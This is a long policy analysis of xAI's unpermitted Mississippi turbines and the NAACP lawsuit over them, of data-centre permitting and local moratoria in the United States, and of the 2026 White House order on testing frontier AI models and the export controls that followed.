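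The case for an exemption is much stronger for running the current Grok for the military than for training the next one. Serving the Pentagon presumably takes a small part of the plant's 495 megawatts, while training takes a great deal. A judge who believed everything Stanley said could still order xAI to shut down only some of the turbines, such as those without catalysts. Three other models are on the secret networks, which suggests that the military has alternatives, although it says the government version of Grok has features it cannot get elsewhere.

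xAI also told the appeals court that its Southaven facilities support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. That makes the site more important to American AI than Grok alone would. But it also means that part of what the government is defending is a business supplying computing to xAI's own competitors.

The timing weakens the argument as an excuse for skipping the permit. xAI chose to build without one in the summer of 2025, months before the military used Grok against Iran. By the time a court could hear the case, the armed forces and a very large number of customers depended on the plant. This is close to the "too big to ban" strategy that Barry and Pollman found at Uber, but xAI first asked the state regulator and got a written answer in its favour, whereas Uber often didn't ask.

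Congress anticipated that pollution rules might conflict with national security. The Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a plant from the standards for toxic pollutants for up to two years at a time, if the technology to meet them is unavailable and the exemption serves national security. The government was asking for a broader power, the right to end a neighbour's lawsuit whenever it objects.

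### Judge Brown's rulings

The case is before Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi. The government appealed on September 18, before she had ruled on its request, saying the delay amounted to a "constructive denial." Brown held that the appeal was premature, and the appeals court refused to pause the case, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

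On October 19 Brown allowed the government to join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments, "for whatever reason, decline to enforce the Clean Air Act", as Lin reports. This also answered the national security argument, but only in part. If citizens may sue regardless of why the government declines to enforce the law, the court does not need to decide whether national security is a good reason. National security could still come up when she decides whether to shut down the turbines, because courts normally weigh the public interest before granting an injunction.

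The government tried again four days later, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). In the filing, the government repeated the claims about Grok but did not argue that the turbines comply with the Clean Air Act. It pointed out instead that Mississippi's regulator had found no permit was necessary.

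On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She rejected its arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue, that citizen suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, and that xAI's turbines are exempt as mobile sources. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she accepted that the state had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but held that the state's view did not bind the court.

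Brown has not decided whether xAI broke the law. At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The NAACP still has to prove, for example, how much the turbines could emit. But the ruling on mobile sources is a serious setback for xAI, since that exemption was its main reason for not having a permit. The state's letter may help xAI more on penalties, because the Clean Air Act requires judges to consider a company's good faith when setting them.

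The NAACP also asked in May for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues. By late November, its lawyers had not announced a ruling on the request.

### The company's case and the air in Southaven

xAI's supporters in Mississippi emphasise the money. Governor Tate Reeves announced in January 2026 that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven and create hundreds of permanent jobs. He later urged the court to protect "vital state and national interests", and the state says a shutdown would immediately disrupt its economy. In Memphis the mayor, Paul Young, proposed spending a quarter of the city's property tax from xAI on the neighbourhoods around the site. These benefits are real, but most of them come from the data centres. xAI would have brought them to the area with permitted turbines too, only later.

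xAI says that the turbines are "truly temporary". A state order sets a date for removing each one, and nearly a dozen had gone by October. The state has also let some of them stay five months beyond the original year, because the permanent turbines are late. Seen from the neighbourhood, a temporary plant that has grown from three turbines to 69 in little over a year probably doesn't feel very temporary. One NAACP member, a nurse who lives less than a mile away, wears earplugs at night, and other residents have brought a separate suit over the noise.

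The two sides also disagree about whether the turbines have made the air worse. xAI told the appeals court that the Southaven and Memphis area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It also said that monitoring data and expert modelling show that the turbines have not caused violations and will not. The NAACP says that monitors in both places have recorded ozone above the federal standard for the past several years. An area can officially meet the standard while its monitors record ozone above it, because its status stays the same until the EPA changes it.

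The monitoring data do not establish how the turbines have affected air quality. The NAACP itself says the number of high-ozone days in DeSoto County, which includes Southaven, has been rising since 2019, long before xAI arrived. So the turbines did not create the problem, though 1,700 more tons of a pollutant that forms ozone would probably make it worse. xAI's modelling deserves some weight, but it comes from experts hired for the company's defense in a lawsuit. If xAI had applied for a permit, it would have had to submit such modelling to the state before building anything, and the public could have challenged the modelling then.

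### What xAI gained by not waiting

xAI saved roughly seven or eight months in Southaven by running its first turbines without waiting for a permit. MZX Tech applied for the permanent plant's permit sometime after August 1, 2025, and had it by the end of March 2026, so the state needed eight months at most. If xAI had applied for its first turbines when it bought the land in July 2025, and the state had worked at the same speed, xAI could have started building around March 2026. It originally had turbines running within about three months of breaking ground, so it might have had power by May or June. It actually had power by October 2025 at the latest. If the state had taken the full year that the Clean Air Act allows, the gain would have been nearly a year, about as long as the Memphis turbines ran before the county issued a permit.

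Colossus 2 also had a grid connection, so it would not have stood idle all that time. Regulators can move faster when they want to. The NAACP quotes emails between federal and state officials about the "rush to get this permit finalized".

Seven months is longer than the four months between OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, so for once the claim that a safety rule causes a meaningful delay is correct. But the rule would have delayed only xAI, hurting it in its race with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The American lead over China would have shrunk only to the extent that those three companies could not make up for xAI's delay.

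The law allows a penalty of up to $124,426 for each day of violation. For the 455 days from August 1, 2025, to Brown's ruling on October 30, 2026, the maximum is about $57 million. The NAACP makes three separate claims, and the maximum penalty on all three for the whole period would be about $170 million. The total could be much higher if the court counted every turbine as its own violation, but the complaint treats them as one plant. Judges often impose less than the maximum, and the money goes to the US Treasury, not to the people living nearby.

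xAI's own figure for what it would lose if the turbines stopped is "billions of dollars". That isn't quite the value of starting seven months early, and a company fighting an injunction has every reason to give a large number. Still, $170 million is less than a tenth of even $2 billion. A company that expected to pay the full penalty might well have decided to build anyway, in which case the fine works more like a fee for skipping the queue.

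An injunction is a much bigger threat to xAI than a fine, but only while the company still needs the temporary turbines. The NAACP gave notice of its suit in February 2026 and was still waiting for a ruling on the injunction nine months later. If xAI finishes the permanent plant before the court rules, a fine may be the only meaningful penalty left.

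## Data-centre permits, power and local moratoria

A large data centre may need several approvals, including the air permit that xAI did without. Developers complain that these approvals take too long, and since July 2025 the Trump administration has tried to speed up the federal ones. In the same period, hundreds of local governments and the governors of New York and Texas have considered ways to slow construction.

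### The size of the build-out

America's largest technology companies will probably spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Customers take new space almost as soon as it opens. Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports that only 1.4% of the 10.9 gigawatts of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of the year. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

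Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The research firm BloombergNEF expects their power demand to reach 106 gigawatts by 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*.

The largest sites use as much power as a big city. Meta plans to expand its Hyperion campus in Louisiana to as much as 5 gigawatts. Food & Water Watch's *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China* (2026), a campaign group's attack on such projects, equates that to the consumption of about 3.75 million households.

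### The approvals and how long they take

Times vary a great deal between places, so the last column gives only a rough guide.

| Approval | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county | Some months, or more than a year if there is a fight |
| Environmental review | A federal agency, if the project involves federal land, money or permits; some states run their own | Up to one year for a short assessment and two for a full one, under limits Congress set in 2023 |
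| Air permit | State or local agency | Up to a year for a major source of pollution, often less for a minor one |
| Permit to fill wetlands or streams | Army Corps of Engineers | About 45 days under a general permit; the Corps aims for four months for an individual one and often takes longer |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | From about a year to seven years |

The seven-year figure comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves Northern Virginia, which gave it to developers of the largest sites in 2024.

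A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), so waiting a year for a permit before starting would nearly double the schedule. But developers can seek most approvals at the same time, and many projects don't need all of them. A private project on private land usually avoids federal environmental review. *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026) reports that dozens of data centres no longer need federal water permits because a court ruling narrowed the Clean Water Act.

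### What the federal government has changed

On July 23, 2025, the day the White House published its AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14318 to speed up data-centre permits. The order applies to AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to the power lines, gas plants and other equipment that serve them. The order's stated reasons for faster permits are national security, prosperity and scientific leadership.

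The order directs agencies to use categorical exclusions, which exempt types of project from environmental review because those projects rarely do serious harm. It also directs them to presume that federal funding does not trigger a review if it covers less than half of a project's cost. Since most data centres are private projects on private land, these provisions probably help fewer developers than the order's language suggests.

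Building on federal land is a more direct way to avoid local zoning. In January 2025, President Biden ordered agencies to offer sites, on condition that developers bring clean power. Trump revoked that order and issued his own without the condition. The Energy Department chose four of its sites that July, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina.

Grid connection is usually the slowest approval, and states and utilities mostly control it. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write national rules for connecting users of more than 20 megawatts to the transmission system. He wanted quicker decisions for data centres that bring their own power or agree to use less when the grid is strained. In December the commission ordered PJM, which runs the country's largest grid, to write clear rules for data centres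 beside power plants.

In 2026 the EPA took up air permits, with two proposals and one piece of guidance.

- **Earlier building.** In May the EPA proposed letting developers lay foundations, wiring and pipes before they have a major air permit, as long as the work itself emits nothing. Waters (2026), in *EPA Data Center Permits Raise Local Concerns*, found no sign by mid-September that the agency had made the rule final.
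- **Less public notice.** In July it proposed that states could decide whether to announce minor air permits and take comments for 30 days, which federal rules now require. The agency received more than 4,200 comments and had not issued a final rule by October 6, according to Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Draw EPA Rule Pushback*.
- **Off-grid power plants.** Later in July the agency said that its Acid Rain Program does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid, as Jones (2026), in *Data Center Permits Face EPA Oversight Shift*, explains. That programme requires plants to monitor their emissions continuously and report them.

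The EPA says none of this changes the limits on pollution, and that appears to be true. But a limit is harder to enforce if nobody outside the company and the agency knows about the plant, and a permit is harder to refuse once the company has poured the foundations. The notice proposal would also cover chemical plants and medical sterilisers, so Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't moves to suppress pushback on data centers* goes a little far in describing it as an attack on data-centre opponents.

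### How projects get ahead of public scrutiny

Developers often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements. In Arizona, Pima County officials signed one in 2024 for Project Blue, a data-centre complex near Tucson. Residents learned much later that documents linked the project to Amazon. The developer wanted Tucson to annex the land so that the project could get city water, but the city council then refused. Such agreements seem to be normal practice in Virginia, the state with the most data centres. Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby of the University of Mary Washington reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they examined, all with existing or proposed data centres, had signed them. There is no comparable national figure.

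Companies also apply through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy asked state regulators to approve three gas plants to serve a customer called Laidley LLC, which belongs to Meta. Other projects go by code names, such as Project Flo in Indiana and Project Harper in Missouri, both case studies in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026). Nobody seems to have counted how many developers do this. They have a commercial reason to hide their identity, because landowners raise their prices when they learn that the buyer is one of the richest companies in the world. That reason is good until the land sale closes, but it does not justify having residents vote on a project without knowing whose it is.

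A data centre with its own power plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection and some of the public hearings that come with it. The turbines at xAI's sites are the best-known example, but companies also build on-site plants with permits. In New Albany, Ohio, the pipeline company Williams is building gas plants for Meta. Early in 2026, the research firm Cleanview counted 46 data centres that planned to generate their own electricity. Together they made up about 30% of all data-centre capacity then planned in the United States.

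Apart from xAI, clear cases of companies building before they had approval are harder to find. Fortune (2026) reports that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre and that construction began weeks later. By then, the developer had sued over the refusal and the township had settled. The township could not easily afford to defend its decision in court against such a wealthy company, which suggests that a rich developer may not need to break the rules to overcome a refusal.

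Secrecy can also hurt a project. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) lists transparency, or the lack of it, among the main themes in the climate company Relae's study of cancelled projects.

### The federal moratorium bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in March 2026. It would stop construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, protect workers and keep data centres from raising electricity bills. It would also ban exports of AI chips to countries without similar laws.

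The bill stops data-centre construction to get rules about AI models, so even a developer that had solved every local problem with power and water would have to wait for Congress to agree on AI policy. The export ban partly answers the race argument, since China would lose legal access to American chips while American construction stopped. But China would keep its own chips and data centres, and existing American data centres would have to meet all the growth in demand.

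The bill has no realistic chance of overcoming President Trump's veto, but it may get more attention in 2027, when Democrats control the House. The Alabama Reflector reported in November that some of the party's incoming House leaders wanted a national moratorium, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely decides which bills reach the floor.

### New York and Texas

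On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium on new data centres. Her executive order covers those that need more than 50 megawatts (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). It lasts for up to a year while officials study the effects on the grid, water and air. At the time, grid connection requests from large projects in the state, including data centres, totalled more than 12 gigawatts. Maine would have been first, but its governor vetoed the legislature's bill.

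*‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reports that AI's supporters worried other Democratic governors would copy Hochul. The first governor to do so was a Republican, Greg Abbott of Texas, who had said in November 2025 that he wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development". In August 2026 he stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid until its operator, ERCOT, had audited them. In September he also paused approval of their environmental permits, writing to the regulator that data centres "must pay their own way" (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

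KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that the August order could delay about 300 large data centres, though it left out many others. Abbott was running for re-election against Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had also called for a moratorium, and he lost. *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026) reported that regulators began reviewing the permits again two weeks after the vote. ERCOT had not planned to finish its audit until December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). The timing makes the pause on permits look like a campaign measure, although the worries about power and water behind it were real.

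New York may go further. A bill with strict rules for data centres was on its way to Governor Hochul in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

### Counties, towns and ballots

By August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause data-centre construction. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, points out that most of these moratoria give officials time to write standards and are not outright bans. They are still awkward for the industry, which has to lobby hundreds of local governments instead of fifty legislatures. The moratoria are a real patchwork, far more varied than the three state laws on frontier models, and neither the Great American AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act was meant to deal with them.

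In November, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). It cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres. Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that voters worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. These places are not a fair sample of the country, because measures usually get on the ballot where people are already angry, but it is still rare for one side to win nearly everywhere.

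Data centres also came up in contests for higher office. Senator-elect James Talarico of Texas campaigned to end the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026).

### Counting the blocked projects

Three organisations publish counts of the projects that local opposition has stopped, and their numbers differ widely.

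Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counts both blocked and delayed projects. Heatmap, a news site with a data service, counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition, which it finds by surveying officials, regulatory filings and local media. Relae, formerly called Carbon Direct, also counts projects stopped because of community opposition, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*. The Data Center Watch figure for the second quarter comes from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

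| Source | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch, in Fortune | 2025 | 48 projects, $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | 75 projects, $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, in TechSpot | April to June 2026 | 45 projects, $68 billion |
| Heatmap | July to September 2026 | About $130 billion |
| Relae, in Johnson | July to September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |

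Heatmap's total is twice Relae's for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their costs. It puts the year's cancellations by early October at $260 billion or more.

The totals may also exaggerate the loss. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer that loses in one county can try another. A company may blame local opposition when it withdraws a project it could not finance. The dollar figures cover spending planned over several years, so $260 billion of cancellations does not mean that a third of 2026's $800 billion disappeared. All three organisations sell research or services, which gives them some incentive to make the problem look important.

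Capacity is a better measure where it is available. Heatmap found that the 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to Gizmodo. That is less than 5% of what BloombergNEF expects the industry to need in 2035. The losses in 2026 are clearly larger, but Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* finds that the number of projects starting construction is still rising.

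### What actually slows construction

The industry says permits hold it back. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due that year could face delays. About 11 gigawatts of promised capacity showed no sign of construction, although such capacity normally takes at least a year to build. Axios attributes the delays to shortages of power and grid equipment and to community opposition.

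SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual sites, rejects the claim that half of the year's American data-centre capacity is late. It agrees that some projects are badly delayed, including a STACK Infrastructure site for Oracle that hit a permitting impasse and has slipped to 2029. But it says it correctly predicted that most of the cloud company CoreWeave's sites would be on time. The STACK site shows that permitting problems can severely delay a project, but a single case is weak evidence of the average delay.

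Developers often wait longer for equipment than for any permit. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks to arrive, or about two and a half years. Buyers of large gas turbines reported waits of up to seven years. If a developer ordered a transformer and applied for an air permit on the same day, and the permit took a year, the transformer would arrive about 18 months after the permit, so abolishing the permit would not open the data centre any sooner.

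Chips were the main shortage in 2023, but the shortage of power has since become at least as serious. Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that his problem was no longer a lack of chips, and that some might sit in storage because he had nowhere to plug them in.

Grid queues are harder to classify. The wait is partly physical, because substations and lines have to be built, and partly regulatory, because utilities must study each request and new lines need permits. Developers also lengthen the queue by requesting connections in several places and building in only one. Wright's proposals could therefore save more time than faster air permits would, and they don't require anyone to accept dirtier air.

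Permits matter most to a company that has solved its other problems. xAI found turbines it could bring in on trailers, so the air permit became the slowest remaining step. As more companies generate their own power, more will be in that position, and the industry's complaint about air permits will become more accurate.

Unlike delays, local refusals can't be resolved by waiting. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, local governments stopped 11, seven by formal denial and four through zoning bans. The developers withdrew the other five. A federal order on environmental review does not address any of these cases. The administration has mostly been speeding up approvals that it controls, but counties make the decisions that stop projects.

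A local refusal also may not help China. If Tucson turns away a data centre, the developer will probably build it elsewhere in the United States, later and perhaps at a higher price. The race argument would be much stronger against a national moratorium, because American developers would then have to wait or build abroad.

### Is China stirring up the opposition?

Some supporters of the build-out say that China is behind the opposition, and Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, claimed that China was funding it. Food & Water Watch denies this and says that Fox News had to retract its coverage of his claims. The group also argues that O'Leary has no evidence because there can be no evidence for a false claim. This argument is circular, but the burden of proof is on O'Leary, and he has not met it.

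In June 2026 OpenAI published better evidence, though of something much smaller. It reported that people in China had used its models for what looked like covert influence operations. *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate* (Rosen, 2026), an article for AEI, summarises the findings. One group of users generated comments and images saying that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. Another group criticised American tariffs, with instructions to mention Trump and leave out Xi Jinping.

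Rosen calls the report a "blockbuster" and says China has interfered in the debate. He accuses Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez of unknowingly helping Beijing. But he also reports that OpenAI found "no evidence of meaningful breakout beyond its own activity", meaning that hardly anyone outside the operation seems to have noticed it. OpenAI is building some of the world's largest data centres and would benefit if the public thought their critics were controlled by China, so its admission that the campaign had little effect is quite credible.

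OpenAI can see only what people do with its own models, so other Chinese operations may have gone undetected. But it would still be hard to attribute the opposition to them, because Data Center Watch found active groups in 49 states early in 2026, and members of both parties had proposed statewide moratoria in 14. Abbott could tell that Texans were annoyed without any Chinese influence. Some of the fake pro-Chinese criticism of AI also appears to be American, if the Midas Project is right about the accounts it connected to Build American AI.

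Regulators can check whether a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills by looking at who pays for the new lines and power plants, and the answer does not depend on who complains. Rosen himself accepts that some objections to data centres are legitimate.

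## The 2026 executive order on testing frontier models

In May 2026, President Trump prepared to sign an executive order that invited AI companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. He cancelled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, saying the order might endanger America's lead over China. Twelve days later, he signed an almost identical order. Ten days after that, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, one of which the public was already using.

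### Why the White House wanted to test models

Anthropic's Mythos, announced in April 2026, can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code that exploits them. Defenders can use such a model to repair flaws and attackers can use it to break in, so who gets it first matters a great deal. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected companies that make or run critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*.

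The government already had a voluntary testing programme, run by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, points out that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have classified information or advanced cybersecurity skills. The White House was also controlling Mythos informally and, according to press reports that Kahn cites, stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to it. The White House did not watch OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as closely, although OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute had found it almost as capable as Mythos.

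Officials disagreed about what should replace these arrangements. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that some officials wanted to make testing a condition of government contracts and others wanted to require it for every new model. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters signed a letter asking for compulsory testing. The draft order was much milder than any of these proposals.

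### The leaked draft

Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft order in full. Most of the order concerned the government's own cyber defences. Agencies were to secure their networks, hire more cybersecurity staff and set up a clearinghouse with industry to find and patch software flaws.

Under the third section, the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were dangerous enough in cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 90 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government would choose together.

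The draft put the 90-day window before the release to partners, though news reports usually described it as 90 days before public release. A developer that used the whole window and then gave its partners a few weeks with the model would have released it to the public more than 90 days after the government first got access. But 90 days was a maximum, and no developer had to take part. The draft also said that nothing in the section authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

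### May 20 and 21

On May 20, the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, that America was leading China, and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. He added that the order "could have been a blocker".

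Almost everything else about those two days comes from unnamed sources. The most detailed account, Politico's *White House yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns*, cites a senior White House official. The official says that David Sacks, who had left his post as Trump's AI adviser in March, took part in a review of the order that week and seemed content with it. On Wednesday night, by the official's account, Sacks began voicing concern that the voluntary scheme might one day become mandatory, and on Thursday morning he called Trump "unbeknownst to anybody" and "derailed it". Sacks reportedly told the president that companies were already cooperating with the government, and that a federal review could slow innovation and help China.

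The roles of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are disputed. The Washington Post reported that calls from both men and from Sacks persuaded Trump not to sign. Semafor gave a similar account, citing "people familiar with the matter", and added that the callers had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. Musk called the Post's report false, writing, "I still don’t know what was in that executive order". He said that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*.

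Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* says only that Trump spoke with all three men between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk and Meta could also be right, because Trump may have made up his mind before he spoke to them. Axios also quotes an unnamed source who said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some later articles attribute the second remark to Sacks, but Axios does not.

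The claim about Sacks's call is the best supported, because the argument he reportedly made is the one Trump gave in public a few hours later. But Trump had been talking about AI in those terms for more than a year and may not have needed much persuading. Not all of the industry opposed the order, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary testing. Politico reported another explanation, that Trump was annoyed because several chief executives planned to send deputies to the ceremony.

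### Could a voluntary test become a licence?

Opponents of the draft argued that the words "voluntary" and "no licensing" would not protect developers for long. They said companies would not be free in practice to refuse a government test, because a developer that declined would be blamed if its model later helped someone attack a hospital. Accepting would mean waiting while rivals could release their models. In their view, a later administration could also make the tests compulsory, since the NSA would already have built them.

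Five days after the postponement, the law professors Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein answered this objection in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026). They accept much of it. They call 90 days "a real cost in a fast-moving race" and doubt that CAISI has enough staff to review every model in time, since developers had recently released six models in three months. They worry that a secret NSA benchmark would help officials favour some companies over others. They also agree that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one.

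But Frazier and Rozenshtein think the order is worth these drawbacks, because without it the government would still get involved in releases, through private contacts and on terms that officials set case by case. Companies that were unsure whether a new model was safe might put off using it, which would slow the adoption that Sacks wanted to protect. And after a serious AI cyberattack, the White House would improvise under pressure, which they call "a recipe for overreach". Frazier had earlier proposed a similar testing period.

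The two sides disagree mainly about what would happen if there were no order. Sacks seems to have assumed that the government would leave developers alone, while Frazier and Rozenshtein assumed that a model like Mythos would force it to act anyway. The White House had already placed informal limits on Mythos, which supports Frazier and Rozenshtein's assumption.

### The order of June 2

Trump signed the order in private on June 2. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), differs from the leaked draft in two places, apart from a few changes of style.

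| Clause | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | America leads because it refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" | Same |
| Federal cyber defences, hiring and the clearinghouse | Deadlines of 30 and 60 days | Same |
| Which models count | The NSA decides, using classified tests | Same |
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
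| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Same |
| Commerce Department's part | The agencies consult the director of its standards institute | They consult the commerce secretary, through that director |
| Licensing | Nothing in the section authorises it | Same |
| Criminal use of AI | A priority for prosecutors | Same |

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that Sacks obtained the 30-day window, kept the scheme voluntary and limited it to advanced models. The source also said that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the ban on licensing. The May draft already contained all of this except the shorter window. Sacks may have won the other points earlier in the negotiations, but the postponement only shortened the window by 60 days, and some companies had wanted it to be just 14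 days long.

The shorter window partly met Trump's concern in May if he was worried about delay, but the new order was no better than the old one if he feared that a voluntary test would turn into a licence. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, took that second view in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note to clients from the lobbying firm BGR. He wrote that Sacks perhaps "won the battle" of delaying the order but "lost the war".

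Sacks praised the signed order, saying it "expressly forbids the creation of a new licensing, preclearance, or permitting regime", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). This overstates the clause, which says only that nothing in its section authorises such a regime. It does not stop an agency from requiring a licence under another law, as the Commerce Department did ten days later.

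### The export controls of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody.

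Fable 5 was a commercial product with safeguards meant to stop people from using it to hack. The letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had described a way around those safeguards, but only verbally. Anthropic said it reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It also said that the US government had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic wanted access restored, and the government has not published evidence that would let anyone check the company's account.

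The law firm Mayer Brown thinks the letter was new in several ways. The firm's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it had none. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreigners from every country.

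Within a month, the administration used competition with China to argue both against and for oversight of AI companies. In May Trump cited it as a reason not to offer companies a voluntary test, and in his June letter Lutnick cited the danger of Chinese and Russian spies to justify a compulsory licence.

On June 26 Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He then withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, after 19 days.

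Some people suspected that the administration was acting on a grudge against Anthropic, which it had been fighting since February over the company's limits on military uses of Claude. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked, and calls the result "the worst version" of a licensing system. The government then restricted a company with which it was on good terms, which makes a grudge less likely to be the whole explanation.

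### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Officials asked it to limit the release, so it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman announced this as "bad news", although he later spoke well of the process. Stratfor reports that OpenAI said such a process should not become the "long-term default". The administration gave the company what Axios called a green light for a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the planned date.

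OpenAI could in theory have refused the request. But the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it carried an implicit threat after what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. That seems right.

In July two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use new frontier models early. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which reprints the story. The denial may be accurate about the administration's legal powers, but it is a poor description of how OpenAI released GPT-5.6.

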